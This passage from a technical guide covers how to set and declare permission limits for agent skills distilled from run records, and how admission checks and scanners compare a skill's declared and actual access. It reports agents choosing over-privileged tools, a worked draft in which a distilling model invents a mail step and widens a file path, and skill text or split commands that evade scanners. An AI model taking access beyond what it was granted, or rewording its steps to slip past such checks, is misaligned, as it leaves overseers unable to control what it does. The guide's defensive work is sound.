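where $L$ is either G or U, with U including the variable arguments that the reviewer has accepted. The choice affects what the distilling model can add to the report skill:

| Step in the skill | Limit at G | Limit at U |
|---|---|---|
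| Write the weekly file | Passes | Passes |
| Mail the report to the sales team | Passes | Fails |
| Upload the report to a shared drive | Fails | Fails |

The agent held the mail permission without using it, but it had no permission to upload anything. (A shell command might still be able to reach the drive, so the limit on the shell has to exclude this too.)

The main argument for G is that one run is a small sample. Next week's agent might need to read last week's report to resolve a discrepancy, and under U it would have to stop. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* gives some idea of how often a tight list falls short. Its plans covered 91.5% of the calls in runs without an attack, but about 15% of those runs needed at least one tool that the plan left out. Those lists came from plans, though, whereas a list from a successful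 run of the same procedure has already been enough once.

Another advantage of G is that somebody granted it, but that person may not have thought about each permission. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. In other cases the maker of the product chose the permissions. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more than their listed actions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. It could modify and delete email, although the interface advertised only reading. If a run used a connector like this, a limit at G would let the distilled skill delete email too.

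Reducing permissions to those in use is common practice elsewhere. *Ajar* (2026) traces it through phone applications and cloud services, where earlier researchers tried to reduce the gap between the rights granted and the rights used. It also notes that an agent differs in deciding for itself what to ask for. A conventional program's code largely fixes the calls it can make, but an agent may make different calls on its next run. This makes U less dependable for an agent than for a phone application.

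A skill, though, is meant to make the agent repeat the same steps, so U is the better default. Permissions in G but outside U are candidates for review. If the company wants the report mailed, someone with authority over the sales figures can approve that permission for that address. Any permission outside G needs a new grant.

### When the procedure does not fit

A faithful skill should always fit within U, because the original agent finished the job with those permissions. If N extends beyond the limit, something went wrong between the record and the skill. The distilling model may have invented a step or widened an argument too far, or someone may have dropped a necessary call.

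Depending on the cause, a reviewer can delete the invented step, narrow the argument or restore the missing call. If the task does require more permission than the run used, there may be another way to do it that needs less. For example, a skill that uploads a report so that colleagues can see it could instead write the report to a folder they can already read. Failing that, the company can grant the extra permission, test it in a new run and distil the skill again. If nobody is willing to grant it, the skill should not enter the library.

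Adding the missing permission to $D$ so that the skill passes is the wrong fix. The skill would then satisfy $N \subseteq D$ but violate $D \subseteq L$, and the limit would have no effect.

### What the agent accessed and what it needed

Even a correct U can be larger than N, because a run record shows that the agent succeeded with certain permissions but not whether it needed all of them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that, across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with excessive privileges in more than 30% of cases, even though a tool with fewer privileges would have worked. Tu and Tu measured excess against a reviewed set of sufficient permissions for each task. Training reduced the share of attempts in which their 4-billion-parameter model completed the task with excess authority from 4.56% to 0.79%, so it may help to distil skills from agents trained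 to avoid excess authority.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (November 2026) addresses the gap between what an agent accesses and what it needs. An agent may open several files when only one matters, and its record will list them all. The paper looks to a skill's steps for what the work requires, because they describe the necessary operations, tools and files.

The model GLM-5.2 first uses an existing skill to write a concrete task and a step-by-step procedure. An agent then carries out the task, starting other agents (subagents) to handle some of the steps and choosing which tools and files each subagent may use. The environment controls access to the relevant files, so a bad choice can make a step fail. A separate judge model then examines the run without seeing the procedure.

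Of 4,413 runs, 2,871 passed and became training examples. The other 1,542 failed, some for more than one reason. The judge found a wrong or incomplete result in 895 runs, no genuine use of the skill in 431, unnatural behaviour in 385 and access to a protected file in 129. GPT-6 Sol judged a random sample of 100 runs and agreed with the original judge's overall decision on 91. The training examples omit the procedure, so the trained model has to infer suitable permissions from the task.

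The main test was ClawArena-Team, a benchmark of how well an agent manages subagents. Precision here measures how much of the access that the agent grants is necessary. These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in per cent:

| Training | Tool precision | Workspace precision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.9 | 35.4 | 45.0 |
| Full method | 73.3 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Full method without the written procedure | 63.6 | 38.3 | 53.5 |
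| Full method without the judge | 57.7 | 30.5 | 49.2 |
| Full method without the permission choices | 50.9 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Chain-of-Agents data | 55.2 | 22.4 | 48.1 |
| ToolMind data | 42.3 | 24.1 | 46.5 |

The smaller Qwen3.5-4B improved too, from 48.1% to 57.3% on tools and from 21.7% to 43.9% on workspace files. Its task completion rose from 38.8% to 45.0%.

Chain-of-Agents and ToolMind are public collections of agent runs that do not teach which permissions a subagent should have. Training on them helped the larger model complete slightly more tasks but made its permissions less precise. This supports the paper's claim that successful runs alone are a poor guide to which permissions are needed. The version without the permission choices is weaker evidence, because its examples showed the agent starting subagents without specifying their access, which taught it to do the same.

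In one task, the agent had to decide from satellite images, survey data and a legal document whether a reported boundary change was justified. The untrained model gave its image analyst a whole folder and three tools for reading and searching. The trained model gave its analyst two images, one metadata file and only the reading tool. The trained model completed all five rounds of the task, while the untrained model completed four.

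This approach is circular for distilled skills. An existing skill can provide independent information about what a task requires, but a distilled skill gets its steps from the run record. If the original agent opened five files but needed only one, the skill may well tell later agents to open all five. The trained model's workspace precision was also low, still below 60%.

Asking a model to write the permissions in one go is also unreliable. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 terminal tasks with human-reviewed permission labels. A model sees the task and the environment and has to specify which files the agent may read, write or execute. Leading models often left out permissions the task required while granting others that were unused or sensitive. More reasoning made each model more consistent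 in its own kind of error, whether too broad or too tight.

Yan and colleagues did better by splitting the job into two stages. The model first simulates the task to find everything it might need, then checks whether the task justifies each permission. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and reduced successful attacks for every model tested. A distiller has an advantage at the first stage because it can use the record of a real run instead of a simulation, but it still has to check each permission individually at the second.

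The most direct way to test whether a task needs a permission is to remove it and run the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) applies this method to the instruction files that coding agents read in software projects. Its system runs the task once with all the permissions an instruction file requests, then once more for each permission, with only that one removed. If the full and restricted runs both pass the same tests, the task did not need the missing permission. The system flagged all 314 malicious files in its test set and 3 of 85 harmless ones. On average, each file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22.

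For the report skill, the test would take three extra runs, one without the query, one without the shell and one without the file write. The agent can change its plan, so without the shell it might ask the database to add up the totals. If the report were still correct, the company could rewrite the procedure and remove the shell from D. The criteria for a correct report must be independent of the skill. Otherwise, a skill that called for mailing the report could make mailing it part of the definition of success.

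Shi and colleagues describe several problems with removing permissions to find out which ones a skill needs. Removing the right to read one file has no effect if the agent can still read the whole folder, so the software has to confirm that access has shrunk. A failed run does not prove that the missing permission was necessary, because the agent may have failed for another reason. Two permissions that can each be removed alone cannot always be removed together. For example, an agent with two editing tools can do without either one as long as it keeps the other. After removing permissions individually, the company should therefore run the skill again with exactly the set it intends to declare.

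## Writing the limit down in a skill's metadata

Once the company knows which permissions the report skill needs, it has to record them where reviewers and host programs will look, usually in the metadata at the top of SKILL.md. Depending on the host, a declaration there can show reviewers what the skill uses, approve certain calls in advance so that the host doesn't ask the user about them, or restrict the agent to certain calls.

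People often confuse these functions, and the difference matters most for what the declaration omits. Suppose the report skill's list omits send mail. If the list only informs, the agent can still send mail, and the reviewer won't expect it. If the list approves calls in advance, the agent can still send mail, but the host may ask the user first. Only a list that restricts calls prevents the agent from sending mail.

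The open skill format has one field for permissions, `allowed-tools`. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines it as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", although the name suggests a restriction. It marks the field as experimental and warns that support may vary between hosts. When the format came out, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and gave this field as an example.

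Other writers interpret the field in different ways. A tutorial, Claude Ninja's *Allowed Tools*, presents it as a safety boundary that limits a skill to the listed tools. Among software libraries that read skill files, pynydus documents the entries as permitted tools, while zerodep documents them as tools the skill requires. An author who follows the tutorial and lists three tools for Claude Code will remove the prompts for those tools without blocking any others.

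### Claude Code's two fields

In Claude Code, `allowed-tools` lets the agent use the listed tools without asking for permission during the turn that invokes the skill. According to Anthropic, every other tool remains callable under the user's usual permission settings. Settings that deny a call or require a prompt override the skill's grant. The grant ends when the user sends another message, and invoking the skill again restores it.

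So `allowed-tools` does not limit a skill to D ∩ C, the permissions in both its declaration and the caller's set. The agent can still call anything in C, and D only affects which calls need a permission prompt. The grant also covers the whole turn, not just the skill's own steps. If the sales manager asks in one message for the weekly report and a tidier archive folder, a shell grant in the report skill covers the commands that tidy the folder too.

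A second field, `disallowed-tools`, does restrict the agent by removing the listed tools until the user's next message. The skill's instructions stay in the conversation after that, so the removal can end while the agent is still following the skill. For example, if the manager replies "add last week's totals too", the agent may continue the report with its mail tool available again. A block that has to last should go in the permission settings as a deny rule.

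Claude Code ignores a field name it doesn't recognise and gives no error. If the metadata has a syntax error, the skill loads with none of its fields set. If the lost field was meant to grant tools, the worst result is extra permission prompts. Losing a field meant to block tools is worse, because an author who types `disallowed_tools` instead of `disallowed-tools` has blocked nothing and may not notice.

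Claude Code also has a trust dialog for folders, but the user's answer doesn't affect `allowed-tools`. The grant in a project's skill applies even during a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never trusted. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad access this way and advises reviewing the field before running Claude Code in a repository. This is a particular concern for distilled skills, because a model may have written the metadata.

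An administrator can make Claude Code ignore `allowed-tools` in project and personal skills by turning on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`. The listed tools then go through the organisation's own rules and the normal prompt. The `/status` command shows which skills have had their grants ignored during the session.

### The report skill written three ways

Suppose Claude Code knows the company's query tool as `mcp__sales__query` and its mail tool as `mcp__mail__send`, and the totals script is in the skill's folder. Version 1 of the skill has a name and a description but no permission field. Versions 2 and 3 add these lines:

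```yaml
# Version 2: a broad shell grant
allowed-tools: Bash

# Version 3: narrow grants plus removals
allowed-tools: mcp__sales__query Bash(${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}/scripts/totals.py *)
disallowed-tools: Read mcp__mail__send
```

`Bash` is the shell tool, `${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}` stands for the skill's own folder, and the asterisk accepts any arguments. The table shows what happens when the administrator's agent invokes each version, assuming that Claude Code would ask before each of these calls by default:

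| Call | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the database | Asks | Asks | Runs |
| Run the totals script | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Run any other shell command | Asks | Runs | Asks |
| Write a file | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Read a file with the file-read tool | Asks | Asks | Blocked |
| Send mail with the mail tool | Asks | Asks | Blocked |
| Update the database | Asks | Asks | Asks |

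Version 1 approves nothing and blocks nothing. It is a reasonable choice if someone is present to answer the prompts.

Version 2 is the shortest declaration and grants the most access. The original run used the shell for one script, but this line approves every command the administrator's account can run, including one that prints the staff's commission records. It also saves few prompts, because the query and the file write still need approval.

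Version 3 comes closest to U, the permissions the run used. It leaves out file write because a plain `Write` entry would approve changes to the price list as well as the weekly report. The skill still needs to write files, so the user's settings or a prompt must determine whether it can. The grant for the query tool approves any query the database account accepts, so the account's own permissions have to limit the skill to the orders table.

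The last row of the table shows a more serious weakness. The original agent had no tool for updating the database, so an author working from its run record would not know to remove one. The administrator has such a tool, and the skill can still request it. A permission limit should exclude everything outside it, but a list of removals excludes only the tools its author thought of.

Neither field can limit a skill to a fixed set of tools. The closest option is to combine `context: fork`, which runs the skill in a subagent, with the `agent` field, which selects the type of subagent. The company can configure a subagent type with only the tools the report needs. The limit is then in the subagent's configuration, and the skill's metadata only specifies which subagent type to use.

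### Other places the skill may run

GitHub's Copilot CLI, another coding agent, also treats `allowed-tools` as advance approval. According to GitHub, Copilot will ask before using a tool the field does not list. GitHub's example skill converts images with one bundled script and pre-approves `shell`. GitHub warns against pre-approving `shell` unless the user has reviewed the skill and its scripts and fully trusts their source, because hidden instructions could then run any command. Xia and colleagues point out that approving the shell in this example extends trust well beyond the one conversion script.

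Copilot can also restrict tools, but the person starting the session sets the restrictions, not the skill's author. The command-line option `--available-tools` sets which tools exist for the session, and `--allow-tool` sets which of them run without a prompt. In GitHub's example, Copilot can explore code, edit it and commit changes, but can't push them or reach the internet. GitHub says deny rules take precedence even when the user has allowed everything else. Listing the available tools suits a permission limit better than Claude Code's removals, because any tool left off the list is unavailable.

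Moving a skill between products can also remove part of its declaration. Claude Code added the `disallowed-tools` field to the standard format, but claude.ai rejects any uploaded file that contains a field outside the standard's six. If version 3's author deletes that line to make the upload work, the uploaded skill keeps its tool grants but no longer removes any tools.

### How often skills declare permissions

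Most skills declare no permissions. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) collected 41,662 skills, 18,463 from the registry skills.sh and 23,199 from ordinary GitHub projects. They kept registry skills with at least 20 installs and projects with at least 10 stars, and excluded projects that mainly collect skills. Among the 29,450 skills for software engineering, 14.95% of the registry skills and 12.47% of the project skills used `allowed-tools`. Only 3–4% used `compatibility`, a free-text field where an author can mention that a skill needs the internet.

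*We scanned 17,000 Claude Code skills. 39% run shell commands*, a report from the makers of the skill-tracking tool skil-lock, compared the tools that skills declare with the commands they contain. The scan covered 17,065 skills from 392 public repositories and looked for literal commands in code blocks and bundled scripts. It found shell commands in 6,615 skills (38.8%), but only 690 (4.0%) listed Bash in `allowed-tools`. So at least 5,925 of the skills with shell commands, about 90%, did not list it. The sample came from the first 500 results of a GitHub search, so it is not random, and it includes many copies. The scan also missed commands that a skill describes in prose or assembles while running, so the true number of skills with shell commands is probably higher.

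Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed comparison in *Beyond Maliciousness*. In July and August 2026 they examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, leaving out the most popular skills and those nobody used. A Claude model read every file in each skill and inferred what the skill could do. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox (an isolated environment) while software recorded its actions. They found evidence that half the skills could run shell commands, 31% could reach the network and 13% could read credentials.

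Of the 6,061 skills with readable metadata, 770 declared any tools, which is 12.7%. Pandey and colleagues compared those declarations with the inferred capabilities, using the five kinds of capability that the field can express:

| Declaration | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the skill's contents | 166 | 22% |
| Left out something the skill could do | 300 | 39% |
| Listed something the skill did not need | 147 | 19% |
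| Did both | 157 | 20% |

Overall, 59% of the declarations understated what the skill could do. Authors tended to leave out shell and network access and to list file reading unnecessarily. The sandbox runs offer some support for this finding, since 91 of the 770 skills used at least one comparable capability and 54 of those used a kind they had not declared. Authors on ClawHub declared tools almost twice as often as those on skillsmp, but 88% of their declarations were too narrow, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

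These figures depend on a model's reading of each skill. The scanner belongs to Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. Human reviewers tested its verdicts on malice in the paper, so the capability labels behind the 59% figure are largely unchecked. One publisher also supplied 266 of the skills. The finding that few skills declare anything is much more reliable, since it only requires reading a field, and Gao and colleagues found similar rates in other collections.

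Understating a skill's reach is also not always a mistake. The field grants approval, so an author who wants users to see a prompt before each shell command is right to leave Bash out. The omission misleads a reviewer who reads the field as an inventory, but it keeps the prompts. By contrast, the 304 declarations that listed too much reduced users' protection, because they removed prompts for tools the skill did not need.

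Pandey and colleagues contrast this with phone apps and browser extensions, where earlier studies found that developers mostly requested too many permissions. Those platforms enforce their permissions, so an app that requests too few breaks and its developer finds out, whereas a skill that declares too few works just as well. None of the three studies separates distilled skills from hand-written ones, but a distilling model gets no more feedback from a missing entry than a human author does.

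### Fields for credentials, environment and network

`allowed-tools` can list tools, and on some hosts particular commands, but it cannot record that a skill reads a password from an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to a program). A reviewer of the report skill would most want to know this, because the totals script needs no password and should not try to read one.

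Pandey and colleagues found four proposals in the standard's own repository for fields that would fill this gap, covering credentials, capabilities, environment access and required permissions. All four were still open in late August 2026. SkillGuard, a research system, defines its own permission vocabulary and enforces it while a skill runs. AutoVault, a product for storing skills, already has two kinds of author declaration. Its `tools_required` field lists the tools that the instructions use, and the product checks that list against the instructions. A separate `capabilities` block describes network and file access for reviewers and agents to read.

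Better fields would let careful authors write better declarations, but most authors already leave `allowed-tools` out and may not fill in new fields either. Pandey and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a system in which a marketplace or an independent assessor writes a profile of each skill from its contents and attaches it to the exact version inspected. The entries are easier to fill in for a distilled skill, because software can copy most of them from U once someone has reviewed U.

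A company doesn't have to wait for the standard to change. The format's `metadata` field accepts any pairs of names and text values, so the report skill can carry its full limit there:

```yaml
metadata:
  limit-basis: "used set, sales report run of 2026-11-30"
  limit-approved-by: "sales manager"
  limit-reads: "orders table"
  limit-runs: "scripts/totals.py"
  limit-writes: "reports/sales-{date}.csv, new files only"
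  limit-credentials: "read-only sales database account"
  limit-network: "sales database only"
```

Claude Code does not act on the `metadata` field, so its entries don't grant or block anything by themselves. But they state the limit explicitly, so a reviewer or the company's own software can check the procedure against it. `metadata` is also one of the six standard fields, so an upload that would reject `disallowed-tools` accepts it.

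### Rules for a usable declaration

1. **Fill in the declaration from the reviewed limit.** Ordinary code can copy the entries. The distilling model should not write them, because it could then approve a step it had invented.
2. **Keep the full declaration separate from the advance approvals.** D should list everything the procedure needs, including the file write. `allowed-tools` should list only the part of D that the company is content to let run without a prompt.
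3. **Name the script or command, never the whole shell.** If a host cannot express anything narrower than the shell, leave it out and accept the prompt.
4. **Include resources and destinations, not only tools.** Write "none" where the skill needs no network or credentials, so that a reviewer can tell a decision from an oversight.
5. **Name credentials without including them.** Anyone who can read the skill can read its metadata.
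6. **Record the source.** A later reviewer needs to know which run the limit came from, whether it uses G or U, and who approved it.
7. **Put lasting blocks in the host's settings.** A removal in the skill's own metadata ends with the turn and misses tools that its author did not know about.
8. **Test the declaration on every host that will use it.** Try a call that should run, one that should prompt and one that the host should block. A misspelt field name will not produce an error, but the third call will go through.

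## Checking the procedure against its declaration

A skill's procedure can include actions that its declaration omits. For example, a distilling model can declare a query, a script and a file write, then add a step that sends mail, and the host will still load the skill. The company therefore needs an admission check, which a proposed skill must pass before agents can find and use it. The check compares the declared set, D, with the permission limit, L, and with the called set, A. The company already has D and L, but A is harder to get because software has to work it out from the skill's instructions and code.

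### The admission check

1. Parse the metadata at the top of SKILL.md and list the permissions it declares. This gives D.
2. Extract every call from the instructions, the bundled scripts and any other file that the instructions tell the agent to open.
3. Map each call to a tool, a resource and a range of arguments, as for the run record. This gives A. If the software cannot tell what a call will touch, it records the widest permission the call could use.
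4. Fetch L from the company's own records and compare the three sets.

L should not come from the skill's folder, because whoever wrote the skill could have changed the copy there. The comparison can find three faults:

| Fault | Test | What is wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-declaration | $A \setminus D$ is not empty | A step uses a permission that the declaration omits | Send to a person |
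| Excess | $D \setminus A$ is not empty | The declaration lists a permission that no step uses | Narrow D |
| Escalation | $D \setminus L$ is not empty | The declaration goes beyond the limit | Reject |

A wide entry covers a narrower one, so `reports/{file}` covers `reports/sales-{date}.csv` but not the reverse. A skill with none of these faults satisfies

$$A = D \subseteq L.$$

When a skill under-declares its permissions, a person has to choose between two remedies. NVIDIA, which makes the skill scanner SkillSpector, advises authors to update the permissions or remove the undeclared behaviour. For a distilled skill, the missing permission can be added only if it lies within L.

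Code can correct excess by deleting the unused entry from the declaration. If the software missed a call when it worked out A, the deletion may break the skill on a host that enforces D, but somebody will notice and restore the entry. Escalation is grounds for rejection because editing the declaration alone cannot make the procedure acceptable if it uses the extra permission.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar check. Its software builds one list of capabilities from a skill's metadata and descriptions, and another from its code and instructions. A skill fails if it does something undisclosed or declares a permission it never uses. That rule covers the first two faults. A distilled skill also needs the comparison with L, because its declaration can match its procedure exactly while both go beyond what the run did.

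A skill with no declaration has an empty D, so every call in it is under-declared. Since most published skills declare nothing, a company that applied this check to a public registry would send nearly all of them to a person for review. Distilled skills should need less manual review, because code can copy their declarations from the reviewed limit.

### A draft with three faults

Suppose the company instead lets the distilling model write both the declaration and the steps of the report skill. The limit is U, as reviewed. It allows a query on the orders table, the script `totals.py`, and new files named `reports/sales-{date}.csv`. The model produces this draft:

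```text
metadata:
  limit-reads: "orders table"
  limit-runs: "scripts/totals.py"
  limit-writes: "reports/{file}"

1. Query the orders table for the week's revenue, totalled by region.
2. Write the totals to reports/{file}, using the name the user gives.
3. Mail the report to the sales team.
```

| Permission | In A | In D | In L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the orders table | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
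| Run `totals.py` | No | Yes | Yes | Excess: delete the entry |
| Write any file in the reports folder | Yes | Yes | No | Escalation: reject |
| Send mail to the sales team | Yes | No | No | Under-declaration: send to a person |

The first step has the database add up the revenue, so no step runs the script and its entry can be removed from the declaration. The new query needs no extra permission, but the original run did not test it, so the company should try it once before admitting the skill.

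The limit matters for the file write because a comparison of the declaration and the procedure would pass it. The two agree, but the skill could now overwrite another team's report. The distilling model has to restore the date pattern in both.

The mail step is outside U, so the reviewer has to get it approved or delete it. The software then repeats the whole check, since any of these edits could introduce another fault.

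### Finding the calls

Software can extract calls with pattern rules, program analysis or a language model.

Pattern rules search for fixed forms of text, such as a download command whose output goes straight into a shell. They are fast and give the same answer every time, but a small change in wording can defeat them. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) tested a pattern-based classifier on commands rewritten without changing their effect. Their company, Pheo Inc, makes the classifier as part of a run-time gate for agents' actions. The classifier recognised all 35 commands that were wrapped inside another shell or chained to harmless ones, but only one of five with unusual quoting and none of three that were split so that one command downloaded a script and another ran it.

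Patterns can also match too much. Earlier versions of Pheo's classifier treated an ordinary install command as running remote code if a web address appeared hundreds of characters away in the documentation.

Program analysis parses a script into a syntax tree and traces how values move through it. For `totals.py`, it could show that the script reads the query results and that the output path comes from an argument. This describes the resources a script uses much better than a search for the word "write" does, but it works only on code, and most of the excess in published skills is in prose. In a large survey, *SkillScope* found excessive actions in the instructions of 5,541 skills and in the code of 1,498, with 449 skills in both groups.

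A language model can recognise that "share the figures with the usual people" probably means sending mail, even though the sentence names no tool. But models disagree, and a skill's wording can mislead them. *SkillScope* had four models flag possibly excessive actions among the same 2,113 actions. Depending on the model, they found 85% to 99% of the truly excessive actions, and 55% to 69% of the actions they flagged were truly excessive. This step deliberately flags too many actions, because later tests remove the false alarms. Taneja and Weber cite other research in which changing only a skill's text evaded pattern-based and model-based scanners at rates from 36.5% to 100%.

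One safeguard is to make the model quote the text that supports each entry, as Unit 42 does for claimed capabilities. Code can then confirm that the quotation exists, and a reviewer can read it in a few seconds. This helps catch invented calls, but not calls the model overlooked.

The methods work best together. SkillSpector covers 64 patterns in 16 categories, according to NVIDIA, and can also use a model to assess risks that depend on intent. An admission check should include a call in A if any method finds it. For the draft report skill, pattern rules would find the file path and a model would find the mail step.

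### What SkillFortify proves

SkillFortify, the system in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, compares a skill with its declaration and offers a mathematical guarantee about the result. It uses four access levels, in order:

$$\text{none} \sqsubseteq \text{read} \sqsubseteq \text{write} \sqsubseteq \text{admin}.$$

A skill has one permission level for each of eight resources: files, network, environment variables, shell, other skills, clipboard, browser and database. The "admin" level adds the right to change other people's access.

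The analyser parses the skill into commands, web addresses, environment variables and blocks of code, then applies a rule to each. A web address implies at least read access to the network, and a method that sends or changes data, such as POST or DELETE, implies write access. Any shell command implies write access to the shell, even if it only prints the date. When several operations use the same resource, the analyser keeps the highest access level.

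The inferred set is meant to over-approximate the skill's behaviour, so it may include access the skill never uses but should not omit any that it does use. Both branches of an "if" statement count, although only one will run. Repeating a loop does not change the set, because a level can only rise and the first pass has already raised it.

Let $I(r)$ be the inferred level for resource $r$ and $D(r)$ the declared level. The skill passes if $I(r) \sqsubseteq D(r)$ for all eight resources. The soundness theorem states that, if it passes, every access to $r$ at some level $\ell$ in any execution satisfies

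$$\ell \sqsubseteq I(r) \sqsubseteq D(r).$$

A skill passes the check if its inferred access level is no higher than its declared level. A skill that passes will stay within its declared level, provided the analyser has found every operation the skill can perform and given each a level at least as high as the real one. For example, suppose the report skill declares read access to the database but contains an SQL command that marks orders as closed. The inferred level is write, which is above read, so the skill fails.

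The paper's guarantee covers only the operations the analyser extracts. It excludes commands assembled while a script runs, web addresses read from a file, and whatever a model decides to do after reading the instructions. A pass therefore does not prove that the skill will stay within its declaration, although these exclusions do not disprove the theorem, which makes no claim about behaviour the analyser does not model.

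The rules can also assign levels that are too low. For example, `curl` sends data with POST when a command includes `-d`, even if the word "POST" does not appear. A rule that looked only for that word would assign read access when the real level was write.

SkillFortify's categories are too broad to enforce the report skill's limit. Writing to either `reports/sales-{date}.csv` or `reports/{file}` counts as write access to files, so the escalation in the draft would pass the check. Mail is not one of its eight resources, and none of the published rules would clearly catch a sentence telling the agent to mail a report.

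On a test set of 540 skills, SkillFortify flagged 250 of the 270 malicious ones and none of the 270 harmless ones. Of the 20 it missed, 12 relied on misleading names, which no analysis of one skill's contents could reveal. The scan took about 0.3 seconds.

These results provide little evidence about the theorem. The test counted a skill as detected if the analyser reported any finding of at least medium severity, and all 250 detections came from matching against known attack patterns. The harmless skills were also artificial. According to the paper, real ones often run programs and use the network, and would be a harder test.

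### The same action under different requests

An admission check runs before the skill receives any requests, so it cannot determine which actions a later request will need. *SkillScope* gives the example of a skill that analyses code repositories. One user asks it to send a report, including details of the local machine, to a shared endpoint. Another asks only for a local summary of risky changes. Sending the report is necessary for the first request but excessive for the second.

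*SkillScope* finds such cases with a graph of the skill's actions and conditions. The graph labels each action with its source (instructions or code), operation and object. For example, "Sync the report to the incident endpoint" has the source "instructions", the operation "send" and the object "report". Links show the order of steps, the movement of data, and where an instruction calls a script and gets a result back, so software can trace a written instruction to the code that carries it out.

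The system then tests actions that might be excessive:

1. A model screens out actions that clearly fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. For each remaining action, software traces the paths through the graph that lead to it.
3. A model writes a user request for each path and creates small test files if the task needs them.
4. An agent carries out the request twice in a sandbox, once with the original skill and once with the action removed or disabled.
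5. A judge model decides whether the request authorised the action, and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.

For a sensitive action $a$ and a request $p$, the rule is

$$\text{Excessive}(a,p) = \neg\,\text{Authorised}(a,p) \;\lor\; \text{Unnecessary}(a,p).$$

An action is excessive if the user did not authorise it, even if the task fails without it. This test is stricter than the one used by Shi and colleagues, who remove permissions and check only whether the task still succeeds.

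The evaluation used 200 real skills, half of them with excessive actions according to human annotators. Two people examined each skill and a third settled disagreements. The table compares the full system with three simplified versions and with MalSkills, the best of six other scanners in the test:

| Method | Excessive skills found, of 100 | False alarms, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| *SkillScope* | 95 | 6 |
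| Model reads the files directly, without the graph | 73 | 25 |
| Requests based only on the skill's description | 76 | 9 |
| Model judges necessity without running the skill | 82 | 25 |
| MalSkills | 86 | 12 |

The comparison with MalSkills is not quite fair, because that scanner looks for malicious skills rather than actions a particular request doesn't need. The simplified versions are a more informative comparison because they used the same model as the full system, GPT-5.1, so the large difference in results came from the graph and the test runs. A newer model might need them less.

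*SkillScope* examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 (9.6%). It generated 16,743 requests for the skills, and 7,033 triggered an excessive action. People reviewed 300 of the flagged skills and upheld about 94% of the results after weighting. Because they reviewed only flagged skills, this doesn't measure how many excessive skills the system missed.

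*SkillScope* rewrites a skill so that an excessive action applies only when a request requires it. Agents using the rewritten skills completed all 249 legitimate tasks. Deleting the actions left agents able to complete only 144, because an action that is excessive for one request may be necessary for another. Rewriting reduced the number of excessive uses from 472 to 54. Some remained partly because agents sometimes missed the new conditions among the skill's other instructions.

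The sales manager might ask for last week's totals without wanting a file. The admission check cannot remove the file write, because the weekly report needs it. The company could make two skills, one to answer revenue questions and one to write the report, and give only the second permission to write.

### Why scanners disagree

Results from ClawHub, the public registry for the agent framework OpenClaw, show why companies should be careful about using a registry's security scan as their admission check. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. A language model called ClawScan also used the three results and other evidence to rate each skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

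| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Share of the 206 skills rated malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines | 5,225 | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code | 4,434 | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities | 32,856 | 6.8% |

The three scanners flagged 35,600 skills between them, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one scanner and 468 by all three. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both.

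The scanners disagree somewhat less than these figures suggest. SkillSpector flagged almost half of all the skills, and it accounts for 91% of those that only one scanner flagged. The other scanners flagged so few skills that its overlap with them could not have been high, but it did flag 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged. The low agreement between VirusTotal and static analysis is harder to explain by flagging rates, since they flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common. After a correction for chance, agreement was still slight for every pair.

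OpenClaw attributes the differences to what each scanner covers. An antivirus engine may detect a password stealer in a bundled file, but it isn't designed to flag instructions that ask for too much access. SkillSpector is more likely to flag those instructions, though it may miss the password stealer.

SkillSpector put 9,641 skills in its most common category, least privilege for tools, which is also the category closest to an admission check. ClawHub's *Permission Footprint Reviewer* page lists the category's three patterns as under-declared capabilities, wildcard permissions and missing declarations. ClawScan rated 4,593 of the 9,641 skills clean, so a clean rating does not mean that a skill's declaration matches its procedure. ClawHub treats SkillSpector's findings as advice and does not automatically block a skill because of them.

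The study also has no reliable ground truth for judging the scanners. Almost all the ratings came from GPT-5.5, and Koc and colleagues describe them as automated labels rather than established facts. The study can therefore show that the scanners disagree, but not which of them is right.

### "Is it malicious?" and "is it permitted?"

Taneja and Weber looked for a different kind of gap in the public version of the ClawHub data, which has 66,192 skills. All three scanners and ClawScan had rated 29,257 of those skills clean. Pheo's classifier found that 705 of the clean skills contained an instruction to do something that many operators forbid an agent to do unattended. In 658 of them, the instruction was to fetch code from the internet and run it. Most of the others contained instructions to read credentials or run destructive commands.

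The total depends heavily on one company, oomol, which supplied 506 of the 705 skills, all with the same line for installing its software. The other 199 came from 134 publishers, most of whom supplied only one skill.

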